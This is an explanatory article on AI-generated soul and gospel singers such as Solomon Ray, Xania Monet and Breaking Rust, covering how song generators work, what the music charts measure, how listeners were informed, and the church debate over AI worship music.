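# Solomon Ray and Sienna Rose: two AI soul singers on the music charts, 2025–2026

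## How AI singers are made and how songs reach a chart

Solomon Ray is a gospel-soul singer whose voice and music come from a song generator, a program that turns a text prompt or lyrics into a finished recording with vocals. Axios' *Synthetic soul* (2025) reported that songs under that name reached No. 1 on Billboard's gospel download chart and on Apple's Christian charts in November 2025. Sienna Rose is a neo-soul singer who had three songs in Spotify's Viral 50 in January 2026, and nearly all the evidence indicates that those recordings are also AI-generated. An AI act is a named singer or band whose recorded voice and music come from a generator, regardless of who writes the lyrics or runs the account.

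### From lyrics to a streaming page

The work usually starts with words. A person can write them, a chatbot such as ChatGPT can, or the two can trade drafts. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, who runs the R&B act Xania Monet, says she writes all the lyrics from her own poems and leaves the music to the song generator Suno, according to a student newspaper at Seton Hall University. Her recordings are still fully AI-generated in the ordinary sense, because the voice and every instrument come out of a machine. Not everyone draws the line there. Luminate's *How Music Streaming Services Are Managing AI Content* (2026) reserves "fully AI" for tracks that a model makes entirely from a text prompt, so a poet's words could move the same song into its "partially AI" class. (Luminate is the company that supplies Billboard with its sales and streaming data.)

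It is hard to know how often a person contributes something substantial to an AI song. SIQA (2026), which runs a weekly chart of AI songs, reported a substantial human contribution in 86% of the 1,743 submissions it received between April and August 2026. But makers submit their own songs, and those who care about charting probably put in more work than most.

The next step is to generate the song. Suno is the best-known program for this, and Udio is its main rival. The user describes a style, pastes in lyrics or has the program write them, and gets back a complete song with lead vocal, backing and mix. Roland (2025), in *Country Update*, found that Nashville songwriters frequently run a song through Suno three times or more to get a version they like, and then still adjust it. They mostly used the program for demos, which are rough recordings that show a singer or label what a song could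 become. An informal rule in the trade kept those recordings off the market, but the AI acts of autumn 2025 ignored it and sold the output directly. Suno claims that its users make as much new music every two weeks as Spotify's whole catalogue holds.

Suno discloses little about how its models work. According to PolitiFact, the company said in a court filing that it trained them on "tens of millions of recordings". Tom Collins, who teaches music engineering technology at the University of Miami, told PolitiFact that such tools use technology similar to ChatGPT's. One common design for these tools closely resembles ChatGPT's.

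Digital sound is a long list of numbers. CD-quality audio has 44,100 per second for each stereo channel, or about eight million per channel for a three-minute song. Predicting them one by one would take an enormous amount of computation, and it would be hard to keep a tune coherent across such a long list. Engineers therefore first train a compressor, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder shrinks each short slice of sound to a few codes from a fixed list, and the decoder rebuilds the waveform from those codes.

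A second model, trained on many recordings and their accompanying text, learns which codes tend to follow which. Given a prompt and lyrics, it predicts the first few codes, adds them to the sequence, and repeats until the song is complete, much as a chatbot extends a sentence. (Other systems start from random noise in the compressed form and clean it up over many steps.) The decoder then turns the result into a waveform and can leave faint traces that detection software looks for.

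At each step the model gives every possible code a probability, and the program picks at random from the likely ones. The same lyrics therefore produce a different song on each run, which is why users keep generating new versions. Nobody has to sing, because the model predicts the voice along with the drums and the organ.

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for copying their recordings without consent to use as training data. Suno answered that the copying was fair use. By late July 2026, Warner had settled with both Suno and Udio, and Universal had settled with Udio, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

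After a song is generated, mastering sets its final loudness and tonal balance so that it doesn't sound thin or quiet beside commercial releases. Online services such as Landr do this automatically. An image generator makes the singer's portrait, and a video generator can make clips for TikTok and Instagram. Axios credited its picture of Solomon Ray as "AI-generated by Christopher Jermaine Townsend". Townsend, the rapper behind the act, had used ChatGPT, Suno and Landr for the music.

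The last step is to get the song onto streaming services. Spotify and Apple Music generally do not take files directly from individual musicians, who instead use a distributor, a company that sends the recording, artwork and credits to all the services at once. Distributors could in principle block AI acts, and some try. Luminate found that, as of June 2026, CD Baby refused both fully and partially AI-generated tracks, TuneCore rejected tracks from generators trained on unlicensed music, and DistroKid accepted AI music if the uploader owned all the rights needed to distribute it. An AI act needs only one of these three, the biggest distributors, to accept its music, and many AI tracks get through. The French streaming service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose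 chart eligibility rules*.

### What each ranking counts

Once a song is on the services it can appear in several rankings, and they measure quite different things.

| Ranking | Compiler | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| iTunes charts | Apple | Paid downloads from Apple's store, with separate lists by country and genre, updated through the day |
| Gospel Digital Song Sales | Billboard | One week's paid US downloads of gospel songs |
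| Digital Song Sales | Billboard | One week's paid US downloads in all genres |
| Hot Gospel Songs | Billboard | One week's US streams, radio airplay and sales of gospel songs, combined |
| Viral 50 | Spotify | How fast a song is spreading |
| Top 50 | Spotify | Number of plays |
| Monthly listeners | Spotify | Separate accounts that played an artist in the past 28 days (a figure on the artist's page, not a chart) |

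The first three are download charts. They exclude streaming, which accounts for 84% of US recorded-music revenue according to YouTube, and count purchases by the shrinking group of people who still buy individual songs.

That group used to be much bigger. In one week of July 2017, the leading country download sold 42,000 copies (Hollabaugh, 2017, *Weekly Register*). By the summer of 2025, 4,000 copies were enough for a remix of Morgan Wallen's "Miami" to enter Country Digital Song Sales at No. 1 (Billboard's *Country Update*, 2025). Miranda Lambert's "Crisco" entered the same chart at No. 13 with 1,000 copies sold in a week of May 2026 (Billboard's *Country Update*, 2026).

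The best-known AI case, "Walk My Walk" by the AI country act Breaking Rust, fits this pattern. It led Country Digital Song Sales in November 2025. 99.5 QYK's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) cited estimates of around 3,000 sales, and Neon Music put the figure at about 2,500. Neither is an official count, but both are believable compared with the 4,000 for "Miami".

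Billboard does not publish sales figures with its gospel download chart, so the number of sales needed to reach No. 1 has to be inferred. The best-selling gospel song cannot outsell the best-selling song overall in the same week, and Wikipedia's *List of Billboard Digital Song Sales number ones of 2025* gives sales of only 6,000 to 8,000 for the overall No. 1 in several weeks of January 2025. Gospel is also a smaller market than country, so a gospel No. 1 may well need fewer sales than "Walk My Walk" did.

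One person could afford to buy enough copies to reach these numbers. At $1.29 a song, a common price on iTunes, 3,000 copies cost about $3,900. In *AI Song Tops Billboard Chart*, Saving Country Music describes buying downloads as a known way to manipulate chart performance and suspects that it contributed to Breaking Rust's success, though a few thousand sincere buyers would produce the same chart position. A No. 1 on a download chart shows that thousands of copies sold in a week, but not whether fans bought them or someone paid to raise the song's position, nor how many people listened without buying. The iTunes charts are even weaker evidence, because Apple publishes no sales figures with them and an afternoon of strong sales can lift a song to the top of a genre list.

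Streaming counts are much larger than download counts. Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas", the most-streamed song in the United States in the first half of 2026, had nearly 571 million on-demand plays, according to ArtistDirect's *Women Dominate Luminates 2026 Midyear Streaming and Radio Charts* (2026). That is about 22 million a week. In March it was selling about 6,000 downloads a week, which Michigan Public (2026) called "a solid number these days", so it had roughly 3,700 plays for every copy sold.

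By comparison, Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" had 3 million total Spotify plays around the time it led its chart, according to Christianity Today. "Choosin' Texas" got that many plays in a day, though its total covers more than one service. The Week's *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated* cited Time magazine's observation that "Walk My Walk" did not appear on the daily country streaming charts of Spotify or Apple Music.

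Since late 2025, AI songs have climbed larger charts. In August 2026, Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) identified an apparently AI-generated hit on the Hot 100, Billboard's main song chart, which combines streams, airplay and sales. That November, an AI ballad topped the chart on the South Korean streaming service Melon for three days, according to The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026).

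Hot Gospel Songs uses the same kind of formula as the Hot 100 but covers one genre. A high place on it is better evidence of listening than a download No. 1, but the chart still combines streams with sales. Billboard gives more weight to streams from paying subscribers than to streams with advertising. YouTube objected to that and stopped supplying its data after 16 January 2026, so positions before and after that date are based on different sets of plays. Michigan Public credits steady sales with helping to keep "Choosin' Texas" above its nearest rival on the Hot 100, and a few thousand purchases should matter more in gospel, which has far fewer streams. The purchases that put a song at the top of the download chart can therefore also help it rise on Hot Gospel Songs. Even without them, a song could reach third place in gospel with a small fraction of the audience that third place in pop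 would require.

### Spotify's measures

According to Spotify, the Viral 50 ranked songs by their recent rise in plays, how often people shared them, and how many people had recently discovered them. *Spotify Discontinues Viral Charts; Releases Statement* (HipHop-N-More, 2026) notes that the company never revealed the exact criteria. Spotify lists its most popular songs in a separate chart, the Top 50, which big releases dominate. On the day Ariana Grande's album *petal* came out in 2026, its songs took the first eight places on the US daily chart, according to *Ariana Grande's "petal" Songs Claim Top 8 Spots On US Spotify* (Cantor, 2026).

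All three grounds favour newcomers. If one song goes from 2,000 plays a day to 60,000 while another holds steady at a million, the first is more "viral" despite having a small fraction of the other's audience. A place in the Viral 50 was therefore good evidence that a song was reaching new listeners quickly, but a poor guide to how many listeners it had.

RouteNote, a music distributor, says the viral ranking was also easier to manipulate than the ordinary charts, through coordinated sharing or automated plays, because it was not based strictly on stream counts. Spotify closed the viral charts in May 2026 and directed listeners to Viral Hits, a playlist chosen by its editors that has more than 8.3 million followers. According to Radio Facts, Spotify said it wanted to focus on features that reflect how people listen now. It did not mention AI acts, several of which had appeared in the rankings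 in the months before.

The number of monthly listeners is the closest measure of how many people hear an artist. Christianity Today reported that Solomon Ray had over 324,000 in November 2025. But the figure counts accounts, and an account that played half a song because it came up in a playlist counts as much as one that played the whole catalogue every day. That alone can make the figure look impressive next to download sales, since a subscriber pays nothing extra to listen once, while a buyer has to choose a song and pay for it.

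Some of the accounts may not belong to real listeners. Deezer, the only streaming service to have quantified the problem, says that up to 85% of plays on fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, generated by bots or similar schemes to collect royalties. Such tracks drew between 1% and 3% of all plays on the service. These figures are averages for Deezer's catalogue, most of which is tracks that hardly anyone has heard of, so they cannot be used to determine whether a particular act's listeners on Spotify were real.

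## June to November 2025: the first AI acts to draw large audiences

Three AI acts found large audiences between June and November 2025, and they differed in how much their makers told the public. The Velvet Sundown passed as a human rock band until listeners and reporters grew suspicious. Telisha Jones publicly identified herself as the creator of the R&B and gospel singer Xania Monet. The country act Breaking Rust credited a songwriter by name, but its profiles did not mention AI.

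### The Velvet Sundown

The Velvet Sundown released its first album, *Floating on Echoes*, on 5 June 2025 and its second, *Dust and Silence*, on 20 June, according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025). The songs were soft folk and country rock in the style of Crosby, Stills, Nash & Young. The band's Spotify page listed four musicians, including "vocalist and mellotron sorcerer Gabe Farrow".

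Playlists probably brought in most of the Velvet Sundown's early listeners. In *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?*, Dalla Riva looked at one called "Vietnam War Music", which mixed the band's songs with recordings by Creedence Clearwater Revival and the Rolling Stones. Someone who searched Spotify for music of that era and shuffled the playlist would mostly hear what they wanted, and would take an occasional Velvet Sundown song for an old one they didn't know. If enough people let it play, Spotify's software would treat that as interest and start recommending the band to others. Dalla Riva noticed that the popular playlists carrying the band seemed to come from only a few accounts, and suspected that the band's makers ran those accounts. He had no proof, and thought it possible but less likely that they had bought plays from bots instead.

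The recommendations also led to the band's exposure. Reddit users found its songs in Discover Weekly, the personal playlist that Spotify compiles for each user, and could learn almost nothing about the musicians. Futurism searched for the four members' names and found no trace of them from before June 2025, apart from a defunct Instagram account for a cat called Milo Rains. Deezer, which had just begun to tag AI music, displayed a notice that some tracks on *Dust and Silence* might be AI-generated. Around the start of July, an Instagram account appeared with plainly AI-generated pictures of the band.

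In an interview published on 2 July, a man calling himself Andrew Frelon told Rolling Stone that he spoke for the band, that it had used Suno and that the project was an "art hoax". The band's official accounts disowned him, and on 3 July he admitted that he had no connection with the band. He had been running a fake X account in its name, and he said he played along with reporters' interview requests to show how poorly journalists check their sources. Frelon may well also have been the person who had posted on X as the band, angrily denying that the music was AI-generated.

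The real account holders confirmed on 5 July that the music was AI-generated. They called the band "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction" but did not name the human or, in that description, the generator. The widely repeated claim that the songs came from Suno is therefore based largely on what an impostor said.

Before the Velvet Sundown passed a million plays, some people already suspected that it was AI-generated, but the band confessed only afterwards. Press accounts often say that nobody knew until after the millionth play. The Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *Music Insiders Call for Warning Labels*, said that the songs gathered more than a million Spotify streams and that their AI origin "later emerged". But an early report, MusicRadar's *There's not a shred of evidence on the internet*, already treated the band as AI-generated when it had almost 350,000 monthly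 listeners. Stereogum's *Spokesman For Fake Band The Velvet Sundown* put the total at just over a million plays in early July, about a week after the Reddit posts. Some of those plays must have come from people who had read about the affair and wanted to hear the fake band.

The audience kept growing as the story spread. By 7 July The Fader was reporting a million monthly listeners, and "Dust on the Wind" reached No. 1 on the Viral 50 in Sweden, Norway and the UK, according to Houston's Eagle. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, said in Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* that listening to such acts jumps when the media cover them and soon falls. UPM's *AI impact on the music industry* (2025) reports that "Dust on the Wind" had a little over 3 million plays by mid-September, a modest total for the best-known song of a band that had been in the news all summer.

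Spotify left the Velvet Sundown's page up, and a third album appeared there on 14 July. The company told NPR that it "doesn't police the tools artists use in their creative process". It had rules against deception and impersonation, but the band had not copied an existing artist. A listener who heard one of the band's songs in Discover Weekly would have seen no warning that it was made with AI.

### Xania Monet

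Xania Monet involved no comparable hoax. Jones, a poet and designer from Mississippi, created the character in 2025 while teaching herself to use AI. Monet's 24-song first album, *Unfolded*, came out in August, and a seven-song EP followed in September. In *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut on a Billboard*, Respers France reported for CNN that Monet's Apple Music profile describes her as an AI figure and names both Jones and Suno.

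Jones demonstrated her method on CBS Mornings (2025) on 5 November. She writes the lyrics first. "How Was I Supposed to Know?", her most successful song, grew out of the death of her father when she was eight. She then gives Suno the lyrics with style prompts, which AfroTech lists: "female voice", "soulful vocals", "slow tempo", "R&B style", "light guitar" and "heavy drums". Jones reviews the versions Suno returns and adjusts them until she has one she wants to release.

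Two of her songs reached Billboard charts in September, and by early November they had reached these positions:

| Song | Billboard chart | Highest position |
|---|---|---|
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?" | R&B Digital Song Sales | 1 |
| | Digital Song Sales (all genres) | 22 |
| | Hot R&B Songs | 20 |
| | Adult R&B Airplay | 30 |
| "Let Go, Let God" | Hot Gospel Songs | 3 |
| | Gospel Digital Song Sales | 3 |
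| | Gospel Streaming Songs | 10 |

The R&B No. 1 was only on a download chart, and 21 songs across all genres sold more copies that week. The gospel placings are stronger evidence of popularity. "Let Go, Let God" entered Hot Gospel Songs at No. 21, according to The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media*, and climbed to third. It also reached the streaming top ten, so people were playing it as well as buying it.

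Monet also had far more plays than the other two acts. Barrett Media's *Xania Monet the First AI Artist Just Cracked Radio* (2025) reported 44.4 million streams by early November and more than $52,000 in royalties, or a little over a dollar per thousand plays. That was a substantial audience for a singer who had released her first song that summer, though Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas" would reach the same total in about two weeks at its 2026 pace.

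Radio play was the more unusual achievement. An airplay chart ranks songs by how much radio stations play them, so programmers have to choose a song, and buying downloads can't move it up the chart. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" entered Adult R&B Airplay at No. 30 on the chart dated 1 November. According to AllHipHop's *AI Artist Xania Monet Makes Billboard History*, 15 reporting stations played it, and its airplay rose 28% in the week of 17 to 23 October. That is a small number of stations, and an airplay chart doesn't measure whether their listeners liked the song.

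Billboard called Monet "the first known AI artist" to get enough airplay to enter one of its radio charts, a phrase Rascoe (2025) quoted on NPR in *AI artist makes debut on Billboard radio chat*. Many outlets dropped the word "known", including Alvarado, who called her the first in the article *Xania Monet*. The word matters because Billboard had warned that it was becoming hard to tell which acts used AI, and one that had not disclosed it could have reached radio earlier.

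According to Taylor (2025), Billboard reported that bids for Monet reached $3 million before Hallwood Media, a company led by the former Interscope executive Neil Jacobson, closed a "multimillion-dollar" deal. The Decoder and DW later gave $3 million as the price, which may be right, but in Taylor's account that figure is the highest bid. The Decoder reported that subsidiaries of the major labels made no offers because their parent companies were suing Suno. Monet was not necessarily the first AI signing of any kind, since Stereogum noted that Hallwood had also recently signed Imoliver, whom the company described as Suno's most-streamed creator.

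The deal angered some working musicians. The R&B singer Kehlani complained that "the person is doing none of the work". Jones answered on CBS that she had put in work and saw AI as a tool. Romel Murphy, Monet's manager, told CNN that they did not want to replace human artists.

Although the maker's name was public, some fans did not realise that Monet was an AI act. Simpson, in *Xania is an extension of me so I look at her*, recounts an exchange in which Jones told her interviewer, Gayle King, that Monet received fan letters. King objected that the letter writers thought Monet was a real person, and Jones replied that Monet was an extension of herself and so, to her, a real person. A note in an Apple Music profile reaches only people who open the profile, not those who hear the song on a car radio.

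King also asked whether it would be acceptable for a white man to use Suno to create a Black R&B singer. Jones hesitated, then said, "I mean... if they created it." Later that month, a Black country singer complained about nearly the reverse.

### Breaking Rust

Breaking Rust rose much faster than Monet. The Needle Drop's *AI-generated country song tops Billboard chart* dates the first song under that name, "Whiskey Don't Talk Back", to 11 October 2025. "Walk My Walk" was No. 1 on Country Digital Song Sales for the week of 8 November, on estimated sales of 2,500 to 3,000. Holler's *Who the Heck is Breaking Rust?* (2025) reported that it also led Spotify's Viral 50 in the United States by 10 November. The song entered the iTunes top ten for all genres as well.

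The streaming figures were larger, though still far below Monet's. CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025) gave Breaking Rust 2.3 million monthly listeners on 14 November and "Walk My Walk" 3.6 million plays. A slightly earlier count by Taste of Country gave the act nearly 2 million monthly listeners and its two most popular songs about 6 million plays in all. The act was barely a month old, so the 28-day listener count covered most of its existence, and those two songs had averaged roughly three plays per listener. Most of the accounts that tried Breaking Rust had evidently not played it much.

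Spotify and Apple Music credit Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as the songwriter and producer of "Walk My Walk." AP's *AI country hit 'Walk My Walk' built on Blanco Brown's sound* reports that the same name appears on the recordings of Defbeatsai, an AI country act with sexually explicit songs. It also reports that one of Defbeatsai's Instagram pages promoted Echo, a music generator whose listed developer is Abraham Abushmais. Abushmais had co-written songs on a 2019 album by the country singer Blanco Brown. He did not respond to AP, so any part he had in "Walk My Walk" remains unconfirmed.

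Brown learned of the song only when many friends messaged him about it. He heard his own phrasing and tone in it and objected to the white cowboy presented as its singer. "It's a white AI man with a Black voice," he told AP. He responded by recording a cover. A friend told Brown that someone had put his name in a prompt, but the resemblance alone can't prove this, because a generator could produce a similar voice from a general description.

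Breaking Rust's profiles did not mention AI. According to an AFP report carried by RNZ (2025), the industry concluded that the act was AI-generated because no singer was named and its pictures and clips were clearly made with AI. AFP also ran "Walk My Walk" through several detectors, which estimate from the audio how likely a recording is to be AI-generated. Their estimates ranged from 60% to 90%. A 60% estimate would be weak evidence by itself, but no singer claimed the widely publicised vocal, which is hard to explain if a human recorded it.

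The Needle Drop wrongly called "Walk My Walk" the first AI-generated song to reach No. 1 on any Billboard chart. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" had led R&B Digital Song Sales two months before. Jones wrote that song's lyrics, but "Walk My Walk" also has a credited human lyricist, so human lyrics are no reason to exclude the earlier song. The Week more carefully called "Walk My Walk" the first AI-generated song to top its particular chart.

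Publicity about the song's No. 1 position then helped keep it there. Saving Country Music's *From Bad to Catastrophic* reported on 13 November that "Walk My Walk" was in its second week at the top and that another AI act, Cain Walker, held third, ninth and eleventh place on the same chart. Many news outlets had wrongly described "Walk My Walk" as the top song in country music, which led curious people to stream and download it. The site repeated its suspicion that someone was buying copies in bulk, but curiosity could account for at least some of the second week's sales.

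### Public knowledge by mid-November 2025

By mid-November, AI singers on the charts no longer surprised anyone who followed the music press. In late October, Billboard had counted at least six AI or AI-assisted artists that had entered its rankings in the previous few months, in genres from gospel to rock, and cautioned that the real number could be higher. FOX 2 Detroit's *Walk My Walk* (2025) cited a Billboard count of at least seven such songs on 14 November. Billboard had also begun to label Breaking Rust and Cain Walker as "virtual acts" on its country download chart, but still counted their sales in the same way as other artists' sales.

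Ordinary listeners had a harder time finding out that an act used AI. Billboard's mark appeared on a chart that few of them read, and Spotify put no equivalent notice on the songs. They could learn about Monet from her profile or from Jones's interviews, but with Breaking Rust they had to infer it from the pictures or come across a news story.

Monet was the most encouraging example for people who might want to make such an act. Jones, who did not sing, had written lyrics, generated the recordings with Suno, reached the gospel top three and got a record deal, all under her own name. Her success prompted Christopher Jermaine Townsend to create Solomon Ray.

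## October to December 2025: Solomon Ray on the gospel charts

Townsend, who raps as Topher, is a Black conservative activist from Mississippi and a former Air Force language analyst. His song "The Patriot" had reached No. 1 on Billboard's rap download chart by early February 2021, about a month after he performed at a Veterans for Trump rally on the day of the storming of the Capitol. According to Christianity Today's *The Current No. 1 Christian Artist Has No Soul* (2025), Spotify removed the song after that day and Instagram stopped him from broadcasting live.

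### How Townsend made "Find Your Rest"

On a phone call with his sister, Townsend felt that "her heart was heavy", so he built "Find Your Rest" around Matthew 11:28, in which Jesus offers rest to the weary. He wrote the words with ChatGPT. He told Billboard, as quoted by Baptist News Global, that he asks for a gospel song with a choir, gives the chatbot lyrics and an idea for the hook, changes the drafts until the words flow as he wants, and then pastes them into Suno. He avoided Suno's own lyric-writing feature because of possible copyright trouble.

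Townsend regenerated each section until he liked it. Every attempt costs Suno credits, and he called the process "pretty expensive". He mixed and mastered the result on Landr and made pictures of the singer on Artlist. He also asked ChatGPT for names that were "biblically sound" and suited a Southern gentleman, and he picked Solomon for the king's wisdom and wealth and Ray for sunshine. At least two human musicians were already using the name Solomon Ray, a worship leader in Montana and a Latin-pop singer from San Diego.

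The finished song is slow and runs just under four minutes. Townsend released it himself on 20 October 2025. The recording is fully AI-generated. Christianity Today also attributed the lyrics to AI, but Townsend contributed to them. The main evidence of how much he contributed is his own description.

Later releases took less time. He began the four-song EP *A Soulful Christmas* one evening and finished it by the next night, including the mastering, the artwork and the upload to the distributor DistroKid.

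### The chart run

| Chart date | Days counted | Gospel Digital Song Sales | Hot Gospel Songs | Digital Song Sales (all genres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | 31 October to 6 November | 2 | 18 | Not on the chart |
| 22 November | 7 to 13 November | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 29 November | 14 to 20 November | 1 | 3 | 11 |

Billboard dates each chart nine days after the last day it covers, which helps to explain the song's rise. The five-song EP *Faithful Soul*, which includes "Find Your Rest", came out on 7 November, the first day covered by the second week in the table. The public argument about Ray started on 19 November, so curiosity about it cannot explain the first No. 1 and could have added sales only on the last two days of the third week.

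Ray did better in sales than in plays. "Find Your Rest" reached No. 11 among downloads in all genres, well above Xania Monet's biggest hit. But according to a mid-November post on Ray's Instagram account, Ray had only 2.6 million streams across all services, a small fraction of Monet's total. Jackson's *'AI Does Not Have the Holy Spirit'* also repeats the account's count of "63-plus radio spins". If that count is right, "Find Your Rest" reached third place on Hot Gospel Songs almost entirely through streams and purchases.

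It is not clear who bought Solomon Ray's music. Complex's *AI Gospel Artist Solomon Ray Sparks Debate* suggests that Townsend's experience online gave the project early visibility. Purchases by his rap fans had already put one of his songs at the top of a download chart, and some of those fans may have bought Solomon Ray's songs too, but there is no direct evidence of that. The rankings also do not rule out bulk buying.

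In mid-November, *Faithful Soul* led the iTunes Christian albums list and Ray's songs held the top two places on the Christian songs list. Relevant's *The Top Christian Artist on iTunes Is AI* called this the first double No. 1 by an AI act in any genre and said it took under three weeks. Both claims resemble a boastful Instagram caption from Ray's account, which Mane quotes in *Viral Chart-Topping Gospel Star Isn't a Human Being*. The three-week claim is doubtful because the same post listed positions from the Billboard chart dated 22 November, which came out around 18 November. By then "Find Your Rest" was four weeks old, and only the EP was under three weeks old.

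Reports also disagree about the second song, "Goodbye Temptation", but they seem to describe different weeks:

- Complex put it at No. 5 on the gospel download chart. It drew on an article that TheGrio published on 19 November, so this is probably the chart dated 22 November.
- American Songwriter's *Forrest Frank Speaks Out After AI-Generated Song Tops the Gospel Chart* put it at No. 2, with "Jesus and My Coffee" fifth and "I Got Faith" sixth. The article quotes an Instagram post that places the iTunes success in the previous week, which points to the chart dated 29 November.
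- Nightingale (2025), in *Christian artists slam AI 'soul singer' after song hits top spot*, also gave No. 2, and cited Christianity Today's report of 21 November. That fits the 29 November chart as well.

By the middle of March 2026, "Goodbye Temptation" had also reached No. 1. A modest number of people buying the whole EP song by song could have put four songs in the download top ten at once, so that result doesn't necessarily mean Ray dominated gospel music. By the time American Songwriter published its article, Ray's album had already dropped to No. 15 on the iTunes Christian list.

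### What listeners were told

Ray's social media pages identified him as an AI act. His Facebook page described him as "AI Voice/Mississippi Soul", and Pollok (2025), in *AI artist tops Christian charts, prompting backlash*, found nearly the same words on Instagram. An Instagram video of a Black man in a maroon suit singing "Silent Night" had a small note at the bottom that read "AI info". Viewers who tapped it learned that the account's owner had added an AI label, which could cover anything from retouching a photo to generating entirely new content. They therefore couldn't tell from the note alone whether a person had sung.

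Ray's Spotify page, by contrast, described a "Mississippi-made soul singer" with "a voice like weathered velvet", who sang as if "testifying from experience". Townsend did come from Mississippi. The text, which Nightingale quotes at length, also mentioned Hammond organ, live bass and slide guitar, though no musician had played any of them. The page carried Spotify's "verified artist" badge, which at the time meant that someone had claimed the profile, not that the singer was human. Critics complained that the streaming pages had no notice about AI. Spotify's rules didn't require one, and Christianity Today noted that the policies the company announced in September still let anonymous creators post AI-generated artists.

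On 19 November, Forrest Frank, one of the most successful singers in Christian pop, warned his Instagram followers that the No. 1 Christian album on iTunes was AI. This was already stated on Ray's social media pages, but Frank reached a much larger audience. Townsend's name became widely known the same day, when he posted his own video and called himself "the man behind the machine". Two days later, Billboard published the interview in which he described his tools.

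Insights' *An AI Named Solomon Ray Now Tops Christian Charts* attributes the act to "a small team", but this looks like a misreading of Relevant, which had mentioned Ray's "moderator", meaning whoever replied to comments on the account. Townsend described doing the work himself.

### Did most listeners think Ray was a man?

Several journalists wrote as though most people thought Ray was human. NewsNation's *AI Christian 'singer' Solomon Ray tops the charts, stirs ethical debate* warned readers that something about the top Christian artist might bother them, then revealed that he was not human. Baptist News Global began with the smiling man on the Christmas cover and the encouragement many felt at seeing white evangelicals welcome a Black singer, then explained that he was AI-generated. These openings are evidence of what the writers expected their readers to think, but not of what Ray's listeners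 thought.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of whether those listeners knew Solomon Ray was AI. The only evidence is a few comments and messages, and it is mixed. "Wait, so Solomon Ray isn't a real person?" one person wrote under Frank's video. Another was shocked to learn the same about a second act, Juno Skye. On the "Silent Night" video, one viewer asked whether the music was AI and another had already decided that it was. The Instagram comments that Mane collected came from people who knew and were angry about it, including one who asked who would perform at concerts.

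These people are not a fair sample of Solomon Ray's listeners. Those who replied to Frank were mostly his followers, and some may never have played a Solomon Ray song. People with strong feelings are also more likely to comment than people who heard a song in a playlist and did not think about the singer.

Townsend told Axios that he had received "thousands of messages" from listeners who felt comforted and spiritually lifted. He had an interest in saying so, and the remark doesn't show whether they knew the voice was AI.

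Better evidence of real confusion comes from the friends of a human singer named Solomon Ray, who leads worship at Fresh Life Church in Kalispell, Montana, and had just released an album and a Christmas single. In November, friends began texting him about how fast his new music was climbing the charts. Some were joking, but others thought the AI act's songs were his. The shared name probably misled them more than the sound did.

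Jon Huff, a worship pastor in Cartersville, Georgia, couldn't tell whether members of his congregation knew that some of the songs they suggested singing were AI-generated, according to Religion Unplugged's *As AI Music Climbs The Charts, Church Leaders Urge Caution And Discernment*.

Some listeners certainly thought Ray was a real man. Ray's Spotify biography encouraged the mistake, so a great many may have made it, but no measurement supports the claim that most did.

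### The dispute over AI worship music

Christians had argued about AI gospel singers before. In 2022 Christianity Today reported on an earlier one. Boone, who defended it, said that Christians who refused to grow with technology would "miss a whole generation". The singer-songwriter Matt Brouwer replied that people were longing for human connection and a break from screens. The earlier AI singer had far less chart success than Ray, and in November 2025 many more musicians felt they had to take a position.

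Frank objected that "at minimum, AI does not have the Holy Spirit inside of it," and he found it "really weird" for people to open their spirits to something that has no spirit. He already avoided secular music and would not listen to Ray either. Frank had a Christmas single out that month and was competing with Ray for listeners, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is right.

The Christian rapper Derek Minor answered that non-believers have written songs that Christians love, and have played guitar, bass or drums on others. Hip-hop producers build tracks on ready-made loops that an atheist may have recorded. Minor also asked, in ChurchLeaders' *Christian Hip-Hop's Derek Minor Responds to Forrest Frank's Concerns*, what would be wrong with a Christian who had taste but little musical talent using AI to worship.

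Minor's examples are a problem for Frank if his rule is that everyone who contributes to a worship song must have the Holy Spirit. Frank could reply that an atheist guitarist at least has a spirit, while a song generator has none, but a guitar has none either. The disagreement depends on whether the generator is more like the guitar or the singer, and Suno generates both the instrumental parts and the vocals.

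Townsend thought of AI as an instrument. He said the music was "an extension of my creativity" and that a Christian had inspired it, even if no Christian performed it. He also said that God could use any vehicle to reach people, and that Frank was doing "more gatekeeping" than uplifting. A comment from Ray's account called AI "a new tool God allowed us to have" and asked why anyone would tear it down if the "fruit is good", meaning the songs brought people closer to God.

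The claim that God can use anything is hard for a Christian to deny, but it would justify a bad sermon as well as a good song, so it doesn't help a church choose its music. The argument from good fruit is more useful because people could check what the songs do for listeners. So far the main evidence is the messages that Townsend says he received.

Supporters also point out that Christians once worried about synthesizers and autotune and now use both. Churches of Christ have historically objected to any mechanical instrument in congregational singing. The Rev. Chris Hope, who runs a church consulting firm in Boston, told Axios that he saw AI as an extension of the electronics churches already use, but he objected to a singer with no life behind the songs. "If you've never been born, how can you be born again?" he asked. Black gospel music comes out of testimony, in which real people tell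 what God has done for them.

Others made the same point about testimony. The Christian influencer April Orgill said a song affected her differently once she knew nobody behind it had struggled with a real problem and found help in God. The songwriter Benji Cowart compared Ray's music to a sermon AI had written for a pastor. Such a sermon might be eloquent, he wrote, but would have no authority or power.

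According to a January 2026 article in TheBlaze, many of Ray's defenders replied that it shouldn't matter who or what sings the songs, because Townsend wrote them. "Find Your Rest" gives this view some support, since the song came from a man's worry about his sister. But ChatGPT wrote some of the lyrics, and the Spotify biography attributed the experience to a fictional character. Townsend could have answered much of this objection by telling the story of the phone call on the page where people heard the song.

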